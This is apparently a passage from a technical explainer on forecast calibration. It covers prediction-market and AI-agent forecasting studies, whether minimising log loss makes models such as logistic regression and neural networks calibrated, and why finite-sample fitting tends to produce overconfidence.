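| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 |
| Cryptocurrency | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 |

If we ignore the intercepts, a slope of 1.83 means that political events priced at 70% a week to a month ahead happened about 82% of the time. A slope of 0.69 means that weather events priced at 90% in the last hour also happened about 82% of the time. Weather traders were therefore overconfident, although professional weather forecasters had been well calibrated fifty years earlier.

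Prices were underconfident in almost every subject more than a month ahead. Political prices were underconfident on both exchanges, with an average slope of 1.64 on Kalshi and 1.31 on Polymarket. On Kalshi, political trades of more than 100 contracts had a slope of 1.74, compared with 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le suggests that large bets by confident partisans on opposite sides cancel out and hold the price near 50%. But on Polymarket the difference in slope was only 0.11, which could easily be due to chance.

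Le's results are compatible with the good average calibration in the *PNAS* study. Almost two thirds of the Kalshi contracts concerned sports or cryptocurrency prices, where the slopes were near 1 shortly before closing, so an average over all contracts is a poor measure of calibration in politics. The two studies also measured time differently. The first quarter of a two-day contract ends 36 hours before it closes, whereas Le found the general underconfidence at horizons of weeks and months.

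The political slopes are less certain than one might expect from 4.9 million trades. Those trades, in Le's Kalshi data, cover only 6,609 contracts, and a single election can settle many contracts at once. If favourites happened to do well in a few big elections, prices would look underconfident even if they had been reasonable.

### Football forecasts by AI agents

Language models can also forecast, but testing them on past events is risky because their training data may include the outcomes. *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (Ding, Guo and Xu, 2026) avoided this by collecting forecasts about 24 hours before each of the tournament's 104 matches. Four AI agents searched the web and gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw after 90 minutes. The paper compared these with probabilities from bookmakers' odds. The Brier score below adds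 up the squared errors for all three outcomes, so giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667.

| Forecaster | Favoured outcome correct | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 69 of 104 | 0.471 | 0.116 |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 71 of 104 | 0.473 | 0.111 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68 of 104 | 0.483 | 0.068 |
| Grok (Expert Mode) | 71 of 104 | 0.471 | 0.097 |
| Betting market | 71 of 104 | 0.469 | – |

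All four agents were underconfident, because the outcomes they rated most likely happened more often than they predicted. Gemini had the lowest ECE but the worst Brier score.

Chance could produce an ECE of this size. Ding and colleagues used ten bins. On 104 matches, a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose confidence fell in five or six of those bins would have an average ECE of 0.08 to 0.09. The shared direction of the errors is better evidence of miscalibration. If an agent's whole curve is above the diagonal, its ECE equals its accuracy minus its average confidence. The standard error of that difference is about 0.046, so the four gaps are between 1.5 and 2.5 standard errors.

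But the four agents are not four independent tests, because they all favoured the same outcome in 92% of the matches. Their probabilities for a win by the first-named team also followed the market's almost exactly. Favourites did well in this tournament. Teams with a market probability of about 48% won 62% of the time, and those at about 62% won 78% of the time. Anyone who followed the odds would have looked underconfident, so we cannot tell from these matches whether the agents tend to be too cautious.

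*LLM-SoccerArena* (Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues, 2026) tested seven language models on the same World Cup, again recording every forecast before the result was known. The study varied whether a model could search the web, whether it had to predict a scoreline or probabilities, and whether it made its forecast before the stage began, 24 hours before kick-off or two hours before. Web search improved the Brier score by only 0.023. Running every combination would produce 84 forecasts per match, but each match has only one result. Since both benchmarks used the same 104 matches, the second can't show whether favourites will do as well in the next tournament.

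### Questions from prediction markets

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) tested six models on a broader set of 3,000 resolved Polymarket questions, on subjects from geopolitics to weather. The models received only the text of each question, with no web search or market price. About half of the questions had resolved by the end of 2024, so their answers could have been in the Claude models' training data. The rest resolved after June 2025, a cutoff chosen to exclude answers memorized in training.

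On the later questions, the four Claude models had Brier scores between 0.183 and 0.192, only slightly better than the 0.216 from always stating the base rate. The smaller of the two Qwen models did worse than the base rate. For Claude Opus, Li and colleagues also split the score into the three parts from the last section.

| Questions | Brier score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
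|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolved by end of 2024 | 0.207 | 0.023 | 0.048 | 0.233 |
| Resolved after June 2025 | 0.193 | 0.012 | 0.034 | 0.215 |

A miscalibration of 0.012 corresponds to a typical gap of about 11 percentage points between stated probability and observed frequency. With 1,500 questions and ten bins, chance would contribute only about 0.001, so most of the miscalibration is real. Removing it would have increased the model's advantage over the base rate from 0.022 to 0.034. The split doesn't show the direction of the errors, because squaring the gaps removes their signs.

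Opus discriminated better on the earlier questions, as we would expect if it remembered some of the answers. It also seemed worse calibrated on them, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two miscalibration terms overlap, so this difference may be due to chance. Li and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Lukas Nel in which leading models were systematically overconfident on 300 Kalshi questions, and most did worse than they would have by always predicting the base rate.

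These results are for language models working from memory, and specialised forecasting systems do much better. In November, Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat top humans on ForecastBench, a benchmark of questions about future events, and in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament. The best are usually specialised systems from start-ups, with general models about six months behind. The change is recent, and as of May 2026 professional forecasters still beat individual bots on another Metaculus leaderboard (*AI forecasting in 2026*).

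Two forecasters can be equally accurate but not equally well calibrated, because better discrimination can make up for worse calibration. These rankings therefore don't show whether an AI system's 90% forecasts come true 90% of the time.

### Predicting its own success

Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked a language model to forecast its own performance. In August 2026, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of settling in one or two focused sessions. It gave a probability of success for each, then spent the next three weeks trying to prove or disprove them all. Khaitan and colleagues excluded 13 conjectures that were already solved or had faulty statements. The model solved 9 of the other 87, and the computer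 program Lean checked the proofs.

| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Solved | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 3 | 0.18 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 3 | 0.38 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |

The average stated probability was 0.617, which implies about 54 solutions. The success rate was 0.103, and the ECE was 0.513. The Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% for every problem. Someone who knew the success rate in advance and stated 10% each time would have scored 0.09. Khaitan and colleagues observe that the model repeatedly treated a plausible reduction of a problem as a full proof. For example, it reduced the problem it rated at 90% to a set of inequalities that it could not prove.

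The stated probabilities still contained some information. A randomly chosen solved problem had a higher probability than a randomly chosen unsolved one about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Four of the 17 problems given probabilities of 75% or above were solved, as were five of the other 70. With only nine successes, the 71% has a standard error of about 10 points, so the evidence that the probabilities distinguished solved from unsolved problems is modest. The successes were also related, since one argument settled two problems and another settled three.

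The model chose its own problems, but keeping only the problems with high forecasts would not make a calibrated forecaster look overconfident, because calibration has to hold at each stated probability separately. The selection does hide how the model behaves below 50%. It might give 5% to many other conjectures and be well calibrated on them.

### Comparing the samples

The studies differ greatly in how many separate questions they contain. The last column of the table below gives the largest standard error that the overall frequency of events or correct answers could have if the questions are independent.

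| Forecasters | Forecasts | Separate questions | Largest chance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and colleagues' volunteers | 494,552 | 344 | 2.7 points |
| Claude Opus after June 2025 | about 1,500 | about 1,500 | 1.3 points |
| Ding and colleagues' four agents | 416 | 104 | 4.9 points |
| ChatGPT on conjectures | 87 | 87 | 5.4 points |

The conjectures are the smallest sample but give the clearest result, because a gap of 51 points is far too large to be luck, even allowing for the related problems. They show that one model was overconfident about one branch of mathematics in August 2026. They are too few to show how language models in general judge their own abilities, and the single forecast of 90% provides almost no evidence about calibration at that probability. The 104 football matches are too few to distinguish mild underconfidence from a month in which favourites happened to win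 more often than usual. The million market forecasts are enough to estimate an overall average, but they are much less informative about rare events such as wars, or about elections, where one result can settle many contracts.

Forecasters also have more information to work with on some questions than on others. A football forecaster can look up the odds, knows roughly how often favourites win, and sees the result the next day. When ChatGPT estimated its chances on a conjecture, it had no market odds to copy and no long record of its attempts at similar problems. Weather forecasters and quiz-takers differed in much the same way. This pattern fits the idea that feedback and known base rates produce good calibration, but the AI studies don't test that idea, because they used different models as well as different questions. A direct test would give the same model both kinds of question, with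 enough of each to detect moderate errors. It would need about 256 independent forecasts at a stated probability of 80% alone for a 5-point error there to be twice the standard error.

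## Does minimising log loss make a model calibrated?

Minimising log loss makes a model calibrated if the model can represent the true probabilities and has enough data to find them. Most real models can't represent them, so the version with the lowest log loss may be badly miscalibrated even with unlimited data. In this section we assume that the training data contain every kind of case and outcome in their true proportions, and the next section covers the errors that finite data cause.

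As the first section proved, the expected log loss for a single event is lowest when the forecast equals the true probability. A model that can give every case its own probability therefore minimises log loss by giving each case its true probability, and true probabilities are calibrated. An older version of *Probability calibration*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, applied this reasoning to logistic regression, stating that it "returns well calibrated predictions by default" because it directly optimises log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) cites this claim as an example of a folklore belief and shows that it is false in general. A newer version of the page says only that logistic regression is "more likely" to be well calibrated.

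### The best model in the family

The argument fails because real models cannot set the probability of each case independently. In logistic regression, for example, the logit must be a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Fitting picks the model with the lowest log loss from such a family, and if the family doesn't contain the true probabilities, that model need not be calibrated.

The toy climate from the first section illustrates this with a family of two models. One is calibrated and predicts a 50% chance of rain every day. The other is underconfident and predicts 75% on wet days and 25% on dry days. The underconfident model always assigns 75% probability to the actual outcome, so its log loss is 0.288, compared with 0.693 for the calibrated model. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the underconfident model.

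Gopalan and Hu describe what minimising a proper loss does achieve. Write f for the model's prediction and f* for the true probability. For squared loss,

E(y − f)² = E(f − f*)² + E(y − f*)².

The last term is the same for every model, so minimising the loss means finding the model in the family that is closest to the truth. The same holds for log loss if we measure distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The closest model may not be calibrated. In the toy climate, the miscalibrated model is closer to the truth than the calibrated one.

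Which model counts as closest also depends on the loss. Suppose the true chance of rain is 50% on nine days out of ten and 100% on the tenth. Model A predicts 50% on the nine days and 1% on the tenth, so its average error is 9.9 points. Model B predicts 70% and 80%, so its average error is 20 points. B still has the lower log loss, because the divergence from the truth is 0.46 for A and 0.10 for B. *Sign Betting for Misspecified Regression* (2026) makes the general point that when the truth is outside the family, the model with the lowest log loss may not have the smallest average error.

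### What logistic regression guarantees

Logistic regression does guarantee something weaker than calibration, and we can derive it from the log loss. For case i with inputs x_i1, x_i2 and so on, the logit is

z_i = a + b₁x_i1 + b₂x_i2 + …

and the prediction p_i is the sigmoid of z_i. In terms of the logit, the log loss of a case is ln(1 + e^z) − yz. Its slope with respect to z is p − y, the prediction minus the outcome. Raising the constant a by a small amount raises every logit by that amount, and raising the weight b_j changes the logit of case i in proportion to x_ij. At the minimum neither change can help, so

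Σ (y_i − p_i) = 0 and Σ (y_i − p_i) x_ij = 0 for every input j.

The first equation means that the average prediction on the training data equals the base rate. The scikit-learn page calls this the balance property. *Goodness-of-Fit Tests and Calibration Machine-Learning Algorithms for Logistic Regression with Sparse Data* (2026) classes it as a weak form of calibration, because a model can have it and still be miscalibrated within subgroups. Together, the equations mean that the errors are uncorrelated with every input, a property known as multiaccuracy. If an input is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the average prediction within that group equals the group's base rate.

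The guarantee covers only the groups that individual inputs mark, not combinations of those groups. *Low-Degree Multicalibration* (2022) gives an example with two yes-or-no inputs where, within one group, logistic regression gives the higher prediction when the outcome is less likely. The table has the same structure and shows how often it rains on four equally common kinds of day.

| | Calm days | Windy days | Average |
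|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 10% | 90% | 50% |
| Summer | 60% | 40% | 50% |
| Average | 35% | 65% | 50% |

A logistic regression with season and wind as separate inputs predicts a 35% chance of rain on calm days and 65% on windy days, whatever the season. Its average prediction matches the frequency of rain for each season and each wind level, so all the equations hold. The calibration curve for all days together is also on the diagonal. But in summer the model predicts a higher chance of rain on windy days than on calm days, although rain is less common on windy days.

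Fitting a logistic regression also determines its calibration intercept and slope on the training data. These are the a and b for which a + bz best fits the outcomes. Because a + bz is also a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, and the fitted model is already the best of those, the intercept is exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1. This rules out general overconfidence or underconfidence on the training data, but the calibration curve can still deviate from the diagonal in other ways.

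If we penalise large weights by adding λ times the sum of the absolute weights to the average log loss, the average of (y − p)x_j only has to lie between −λ and λ, rather than equal zero. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) develops this link between penalised fitting and multiaccuracy.

### Two overlapping classes

Błasiok and colleagues show that a logistic regression can meet all these equations and still be far from calibrated. In their example, two classes are equally common, and the model predicts the class from a single measurement x. In class 0, x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in class 1 it is spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 is therefore 0% when x is below −1, 50% when x is between −1 and 1, and 100% when x is above 1.

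The set-up is symmetric, so the fitted constant is zero and the prediction is the sigmoid of bx. The slope b has to make the errors uncorrelated with x, which works out as

∫₀¹ x tanh(bx/2) dx = ∫₁³ x / (1 + e^(bx)) dx.

The left side comes from the overlap, where the predictions are too extreme, and the right side comes from the regions outside it, where they are not extreme enough. Increasing b raises the left side and lowers the right. The two sides are equal, at about 0.219, when b is 1.447.

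| x | Model's probability of class 1 | True probability |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 5% | 0% |
| −0.9 | 21% | 50% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 79% | 50% |
| 1.1 | 83% | 100% |
| 2 | 95% | 100% |

The calibration curve is a staircase. Class 1 never occurs when the prediction is below 19%, occurs half the time when it is between 19% and 81%, and always occurs when it is above 81%. The ECE is 0.12, and we used exact probabilities throughout, so this error is not due to a small sample. The model is overconfident in the overlap and underconfident outside it, and these errors balance to give a calibration slope of 1.

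The model with b = 0 belongs to the family and is perfectly calibrated, since it gives every case a probability of 50%. The next table compares this model with the fitted model and with decision trees, which split the cases into groups by yes-or-no questions about the inputs and give each group one probability.

| Model | Predictions | Calibrated? | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% everywhere | Yes | 0.693 |
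| Best tree with one split | 0% below −1, 67% above | Yes | 0.477 |
| Logistic regression | Sigmoid of 1.447x | No | 0.424 |
| Tree with two splits (the truth) | 0%, 50%, 100% | Yes | 0.347 |

Splitting the log loss of the logistic regression into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty, as in the section on measuring miscalibration, gives

0.424 = 0.078 − 0.347 + 0.693.

Moving from the constant to the fitted slope increases miscalibration by 0.078 and discrimination by 0.347. Log loss depends only on their combined effect, so minimising it favours the fitted slope despite its worse calibration.

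The failure depends on how x is distributed within each class. If x had a normal distribution in each class, with the same means and variances as before, the true log-odds would be exactly 1.5x. Logistic regression can represent this relationship, so the fitted model would match the true probabilities and its curve would lie on the diagonal. The demonstration on the scikit-learn page is similarly favourable because, according to the page, its artificial data come from a linear mechanism that matches logistic regression. Real data rarely match a model this closely, although well-chosen inputs can improve the match.

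### When relabelling cannot help

We could lower the log loss of the logistic regression in this example from 0.424 to 0.347 without looking at x again, by changing every prediction between 19% and 81% to 50%, every lower one to 0% and every higher one to 100%. Błasiok and colleagues show that, for any strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function applied to its predictions lowers the expected loss.

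To prove it, group the cases by their prediction v, and let r(v) be the frequency of the event in each group. A function of the prediction has to treat everyone in a group alike. Because the loss is strictly proper, the group's expected loss is lowest when its members all get r(v), and higher for any other number. If the model is calibrated, r(v) = v in every group and no relabelling can help. If it is miscalibrated, changing v to r(v) lowers the loss in every group where the two differ. ∎

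Calibration depends on whether relabelling a model's forecasts would lower its log loss, so a model with a higher loss can be better calibrated. The fitted logistic regression has the lowest log loss in its family, but it fails this test because the relabelled model, which has a lower loss, lies outside the family. The constant forecast of 50% has a much higher loss but passes.

Calibrated forecasts do at least as well as any relabelled version of themselves under every proper loss. Gopalan and colleagues trace this result to Foster and Vohra's 1998 work.

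### The post-processing gap

Real models are never perfectly calibrated, so we need a version of this result for small errors. A version that allowed every relabelling would be too strict. The forecaster in the earlier example, who says 49.9% on dry days and 50.1% on wet ones, could lower her squared loss from 0.249 to zero by relabelling, but only because the third digit of her forecast happens to identify the weather.

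Błasiok and colleagues therefore allow only gentle corrections. A correction changes a prediction v to v + η(v), which must stay between 0 and 1, and the adjustment η may not change by more than the prediction does. Predictions that are 0.2 points apart can thus get adjustments that differ by at most 0.2 points. The post-processing gap, or pGap, is the largest reduction in expected squared loss that a gentle correction can achieve. Smooth calibration error, smCE, is the largest average of η(f) × (y − f) over weight functions that obey the same limit and stay between −1 and 1. The theorem states that

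smCE² ≤ pGap ≤ 2 × smCE.

The proof starts by expanding the squared loss after a correction η:

E(y − f − η)² = E(y − f)² − 2E[(y − f)η] + E[η²].

The correction lowers the loss by 2E[(y − f)η] − E[η²]. Since E[(y − f)η] is at most smCE and E[η²] is never negative, no correction can lower the loss by more than 2 × smCE, which proves the upper bound.

For the lower bound, take a weight function η that attains the smooth calibration error, and call that error β. Instead of adjusting the predictions by η, adjust them by βη. The loss then falls by

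2β² − β²E[η²] ≥ β²,

because η² is never more than 1. If the adjustment pushes a prediction below 0 or above 1, move it back to the nearest end. This brings it closer to the outcome, which is itself 0 or 1, so the loss can only fall further. The correction also stays gentle, because β is at most 1 and cutting off the ends adds no sudden jumps. The gap is therefore at least β² = smCE². ∎

The running table of 100 forecasts has a smooth calibration error of 0.03, so by the theorem its gap is between 0.0009 and 0.06. We can also calculate the gap directly. Moving the forecasts to their observed frequencies means adjusting them by +10, +5, 0, −5 and −10 points. The adjustment changes by 5 points for every 20-point step in the forecast, so the correction is gentle. It removes the entire miscalibration term from the Brier score, so the gap is 0.006.

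Neither bound can be improved. If someone always says 60% about a fair coin, the smooth calibration error is 0.1 and the gap is 0.01, exactly the square of the error. For the forecaster who says 49.9% and 50.1%, the smooth calibration error is 0.0005 and the gap is 0.001, almost exactly twice the error. The lower bound is the useful one in practice. If no gentle correction would lower a model's squared loss by more than 0.0001, its smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

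The theorem does not carry over directly to log loss, because log loss has no upper limit. Suppose a model gives almost 0% to events with a true probability of 10%, and almost 100% to events with a true probability of 90%. Its smooth calibration error is only about 0.05, but the amount by which a correction could lower the log loss grows without limit as the predictions approach 0% and 100%. Błasiok and colleagues solve this by correcting the logits instead. The adjustment to a logit may be at most 4 in either direction and may not change by more than the logit does. If no such correction lowers the log loss much, the model's smooth calibration error is small. For instance, if none lowers it by more than 0.0002, the error is at most 0.01. A converse also holds, but for a version of the smooth calibration error defined on the logits. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends results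 of this kind to more than two outcomes.

### Which models can absorb a correction

Whether minimising log loss makes a model calibrated therefore depends on the family of models. If the family contains the corrected version of every model in it, the member with the lowest loss must be calibrated, because otherwise its corrected version would have a lower loss.

A decision tree can represent any correction that depends only on its predicted probabilities, because the correction just changes the numbers in the tree's final groups, called leaves. We can also see directly why the tree is calibrated. Each leaf gives all its cases the same probability, and maximum likelihood sets that probability to the leaf's observed frequency, as it did for the ten days of weather in the first section. This is why the one-split tree in the example is calibrated, even though its log loss is higher than the logistic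 regression's.

Logistic regression can incorporate a correction to its output only if the correction multiplies the logit by a number and adds a constant. The two-class example needs a step-function correction, which no weighted sum of the inputs can produce. One remedy in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* is to alternate between fitting the regression and recalibrating its output until neither step changes anything. The resulting model is calibrated and multiaccurate, but it is no longer a plain logistic regression.

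Penalising complexity does little harm to calibration if correcting the model's predictions adds little complexity. Suppose training minimises squared loss plus λ times a measure of complexity, and a gentle correction never raises that measure by more than 1. If such a correction lowered the loss by more than λ, the corrected model would have a lower total, so the original model could not have been the minimum. A gentle correction can therefore lower the loss by at most λ, which means the smooth calibration error is at most √λ.

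In *L₂-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, Fujisawa and Futami (2025) proved a similar bound for training on a finite sample with a common penalty on the size of the fitted function. They applied it to kernel methods, which build predictions from the similarity between a new case and the training cases. With a single input, the Laplace kernel, a measure of similarity, gives a family that can absorb corrections. With two or more inputs it does not, and the popular Gaussian kernel never does.

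They could still prove that both kernels give a small smooth calibration error, because these families are flexible enough to approximate any reasonable function, including the true one. But the part of the bound that comes from limited data then shrinks like n^(−1/4) instead of n^(−1/2), so halving it takes sixteen times as many cases instead of four. The ability to absorb corrections is therefore sufficient for calibration but not necessary. Their experiments also show how little calibration alone requires. With an extremely strong penalty, kernel logistic regression predicted the base rate for every case, and its calibration error approached zero.

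### What is proved about neural networks

Neural networks are good candidates for absorbing corrections, because a few extra layers can compute the correction from the network's output. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) prove a theorem based on this idea in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks*. They consider the network with the lowest expected squared loss among all networks with n nodes, the small computing units that make up a network. For most values of n, that network is close to calibrated, both overall and within every sufficiently common group that a smaller network with k nodes could pick out. This holds even if no network with n nodes can compute the true probabilities.

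The proof shows that if the best n-node network has a calibration error of γ that a k-node network can detect, adding k + 2 nodes can correct it and lower the loss by at least γ². The best achievable loss starts at no more than 1 and never rises as networks grow, so drops that large can't happen often. At most (k + 2)/γ² sizes are unlucky, meaning that the best network of that size has such an error above γ. With k = 8 and γ = 0.01, the limit is 100,000 sizes. This doesn't rule out miscalibration in networks with a few thousand nodes, but it means that at most 1% of sizes up to ten million are unlucky. Adding a small penalty for each node removes the unlucky sizes.

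The theorem describes the best network of a given size, which may not be the one that training finds. People train networks by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters a little to reduce the loss on a small batch of cases, and nobody has shown that this finds the best network. The paper warns against concluding that fairness "comes for free" from optimising neural networks. The theorem's assumption of unlimited data is more reasonable for large language models, because developers often train them with a single pass through the data. Each batch is then new to the model, so training reduces something close to the expected loss.

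Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove results for actual training procedures with finite data, but under strong conditions. One result is for gradient boosting, which builds a model by adding many small trees, each trained to reduce the remaining errors. They show that its smooth calibration error can fall below any ε after about 1/ε rounds, given about 1/ε² cases, ignoring logarithms and constants. The proof needs trees at least as deep as the number of inputs, and the term in the error bound that accounts for finite data grows with 2 to the power of the depth. With 20 inputs, that factor is about a million. They acknowledge that much shallower trees are often well calibrated in practice.

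Their result for neural networks covers two-layer networks and assumes that a transformed version of the inputs separates the two classes with a margin. Under this condition, gradient descent can bring nearly every prediction close to the actual outcome, which also makes the calibration error small. The proof therefore doesn't explain calibration in the cases where it is most useful, such as the overlapping classes, where the best possible prediction is 50%.

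### The conjecture about deep networks

In their paper on proper losses, Błasiok and colleagues give what they call informal explanations of why a simple correction to the output of a deep network trained in the usual way might not lower the loss much. First, if such a correction would lower the loss, stochastic gradient descent would probably find it before training ended, because a deep network can make it with a small update. Second, if an extra layer would noticeably improve a leading model, its developers would probably have added it and trained the model again. The third explanation relies on a popular but unproven hypothesis that gradient descent behaves as if it were minimising the loss plus a hidden penalty for complexity. If it does, and corrections add little to that penalty, the bound of √λ applies.

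They call the conjecture about gradient descent speculative. Proving it would require defining precisely which networks, training settings and kinds of data it covers, and researchers have not agreed on any of these definitions.

Results from real networks fit the general idea. Błasiok and colleagues cite evidence that, after the poorly calibrated image classifiers of 2017, many later image classifiers and language models were well calibrated again. They attribute the poor calibration of the 2017 generation to small training sets, which those networks could fit perfectly. A correction that would have lowered the loss on new images would not have lowered it on the training images, so training did not produce it. Later networks had so much data that lowering the loss on the training cases also lowered it on new ones.

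But this record is weak evidence for any particular explanation. The theorem shows that good calibration and a small post-processing gap are nearly equivalent, so a well-calibrated network must have a small gap, whatever made it well calibrated. To test the conjecture about gradient descent, researchers would have to measure the gap on new cases during training and check whether it closes because the network learns the missing correction.

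## Why does the error usually run towards overconfidence?

Maximum likelihood treats chance patterns in a finite sample as evidence, along with the real pattern, so the fitted model is usually more confident than the real pattern justifies. The deep image classifiers of 2017 were badly overconfident, but many newer ones are well calibrated, and some of the most recent are underconfident.

### Ten cases that happen to agree

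Suppose a model favours one of two labels in each case, and the favoured label is right with probability 0.9. Training only has to set the confidence, using a single weight w that gives the favoured label a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)). This probability equals 0.9 when w is ln 9, or about 2.2.

With ten training cases, the favoured label is right in all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. When that happens, the average training loss is ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling as w grows. But the favoured label will still be wrong in a tenth of new cases, where the expected log loss is

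0.9 ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1 ln(1 + e^w) = ln(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.1w.

| Weight | Confidence | Training loss | Expected loss on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.313 | 0.413 |
| 2.2 | 90% | 0.105 | 0.325 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.007 | 0.507 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.00005 | 1.000 |

Raising the weight from 2.2 to 5 lowers the training loss by 0.1 but raises the loss on new cases by 0.18. Measuring accuracy would not reveal this problem, because the model favours the same labels at every positive weight.

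No weight minimises the training loss here, so the final confidence depends on when training stops. The same happens in any logistic regression that can separate its training cases perfectly. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) note in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that no best fit then exists and that gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit. Almost every prediction ends up close to 0 or 1.

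### Why the chance errors don't cancel

The other 65% of the time, at least one training case disagrees, and maximum likelihood sets the confidence to the observed share, such as 90% if nine of the ten cases agree or 80% if eight do. Averaged over all possible training sets, the fitted confidence is exactly 90%, so chance can make it too low as well as too high.

A calibration curve, however, groups cases by their forecast. Suppose a model covers many groups of cases, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. It has ten training cases from each group and predicts the group's observed frequency. Some of the groups with a forecast of 100% have a true probability of 99%, but others have a true probability of 85%, and all ten of their training cases were events by chance. By Laplace's rule of succession, the groups in which k out of n training cases were events have an average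 true probability of (k + 1)/(n + 2).

| Forecast | True frequency with 10 training cases per group | True frequency with 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 91.7% | 99.0% |
| 90% | 83.3% | 89.2% |
| 70% | 66.7% | 69.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The model is overconfident at every forecast except 50%, because extreme frequencies in the training data are partly luck, which doesn't carry over to new cases. At a forecast of p, the gap between the forecast and the expected frequency in new cases is (2p − 1)/(n + 2). Since n is the number of cases per parameter, the gap is roughly proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of cases.

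This result depends on how the true probabilities are spread. If every group had a true probability of either 10% or 90%, forecasts of 80% would come true about 90% of the time, so the model would be underconfident in those forecasts.

### Overconfidence in a correct model

Bai and colleagues proved that logistic regression is overconfident even when it is the correct model and has many more cases than parameters. They assume that

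- the d inputs are independent and normally distributed,
- the true logit is a weighted sum of the inputs,
- the fit has no penalty on large weights, and
- the number of inputs d and the number of cases n both grow without limit, while d/n approaches a fixed, sufficiently small number.

Then, at every forecast p between 0.5 and 1, the forecast minus the true frequency converges to a positive number. When d/n is small, this number is about C × d/n, where C depends on p and on the length of the true weight vector. By symmetry, forecasts below 0.5 are too low.

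In the proof, they first consider all cases with the same forecast p. These cases have the same position along the fitted weight vector and vary at random in every other direction. Their true logits therefore equal

m × logit(p) + noise,

where the noise averages zero and m depends on the length of the fitted vector and its angle to the true one. The next step uses earlier results showing that this length and angle settle at fixed values as the data grow.

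The last step shows that the error is always towards overconfidence, for two reasons. First, the fitted vector is the true vector plus an estimation error, which is nearly at right angles to the true vector when there are many inputs. This makes the fitted vector too long, so m is less than 1. Second, the noise lowers the true frequency further, because the sigmoid curve flattens out above 50%. A case whose logit is one unit above the average therefore gains less probability than a case one unit below it loses.

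When the true weight vector has length 1, as in their simulations, their formula implies that forecasts of 75% are about 1.3 percentage points too high with a hundred cases per parameter and roughly 10 points too high with ten. The simulated calibration curves, from 100 inputs and 400 to 10,000 cases, closely matched the theory.

In classical statistics, the number of parameters d stays fixed as the number of cases n grows. The calibration error is then of order 1/√n and about equally likely to be in either direction. Ignoring constants, the bias of d/n exceeds this random error once d is larger than √n, which is only a thousand parameters for a million cases.

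Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues (2022), in *Theoretical characterization of uncertainty in high-dimensional linear classification*, compare logistic regression with a Bayesian method that averages the predictions of all possible weight vectors in proportion to their probability given the data. If its assumptions about the data are right, the Bayesian method is calibrated at every forecast, even with few cases. Laplace's formula is an average of the same kind. The overconfidence thus comes from treating the single best-fitting weight vector as certain to be right.

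They also tested a slightly wrong model by fitting logistic regression to data from a probit model, which uses a slightly different S-shaped curve. More data reduced the overconfidence at a forecast of 75% to about 0.1 points, but not to zero. In the same noisy setting, with fewer than about 2.4 cases per parameter, the model could separate the training data perfectly, and its weights grew without limit. The few cases that still got a forecast of 75% were so close to the boundary between the classes that the predicted outcome occurred only about half the time.

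Bai and colleagues found an exception to their result when they replaced the sigmoid in both the data and the model and changed the loss to match. Any symmetric curve that gets steadily flatter above 50%, as the sigmoid does, still leads to overconfidence at every forecast. But a curve that gets steeper just above 50% before flattening can cause underconfidence. Their example, ½ + (z − sin z)/4π for z between −2π and 2π, did so only for forecasts between about 50% and 51%. Underconfidence at every forecast is impossible, because a curve that never exceeds 100% can't keep getting steeper.

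To test the theorem on real inputs, they fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs from five classes, with 3,072 inputs per photograph. The model was overconfident. They then replaced the true labels with random ones drawn from the fitted model's own probabilities, which made logistic regression the correct model, and fitted it again. The overconfidence got worse, so it cannot have been caused only by using the wrong model.

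### The networks of 2017

In a 2005 comparison of classifiers on yes-or-no tasks, Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found that neural networks were well calibrated, boosted trees were underconfident, and naive Bayes was overconfident. Naive Bayes treats the inputs as independent within each class, so it counts overlapping evidence twice, even when trained on more data. A forecaster would make the same mistake by treating two reports of the same radar image as separate evidence.

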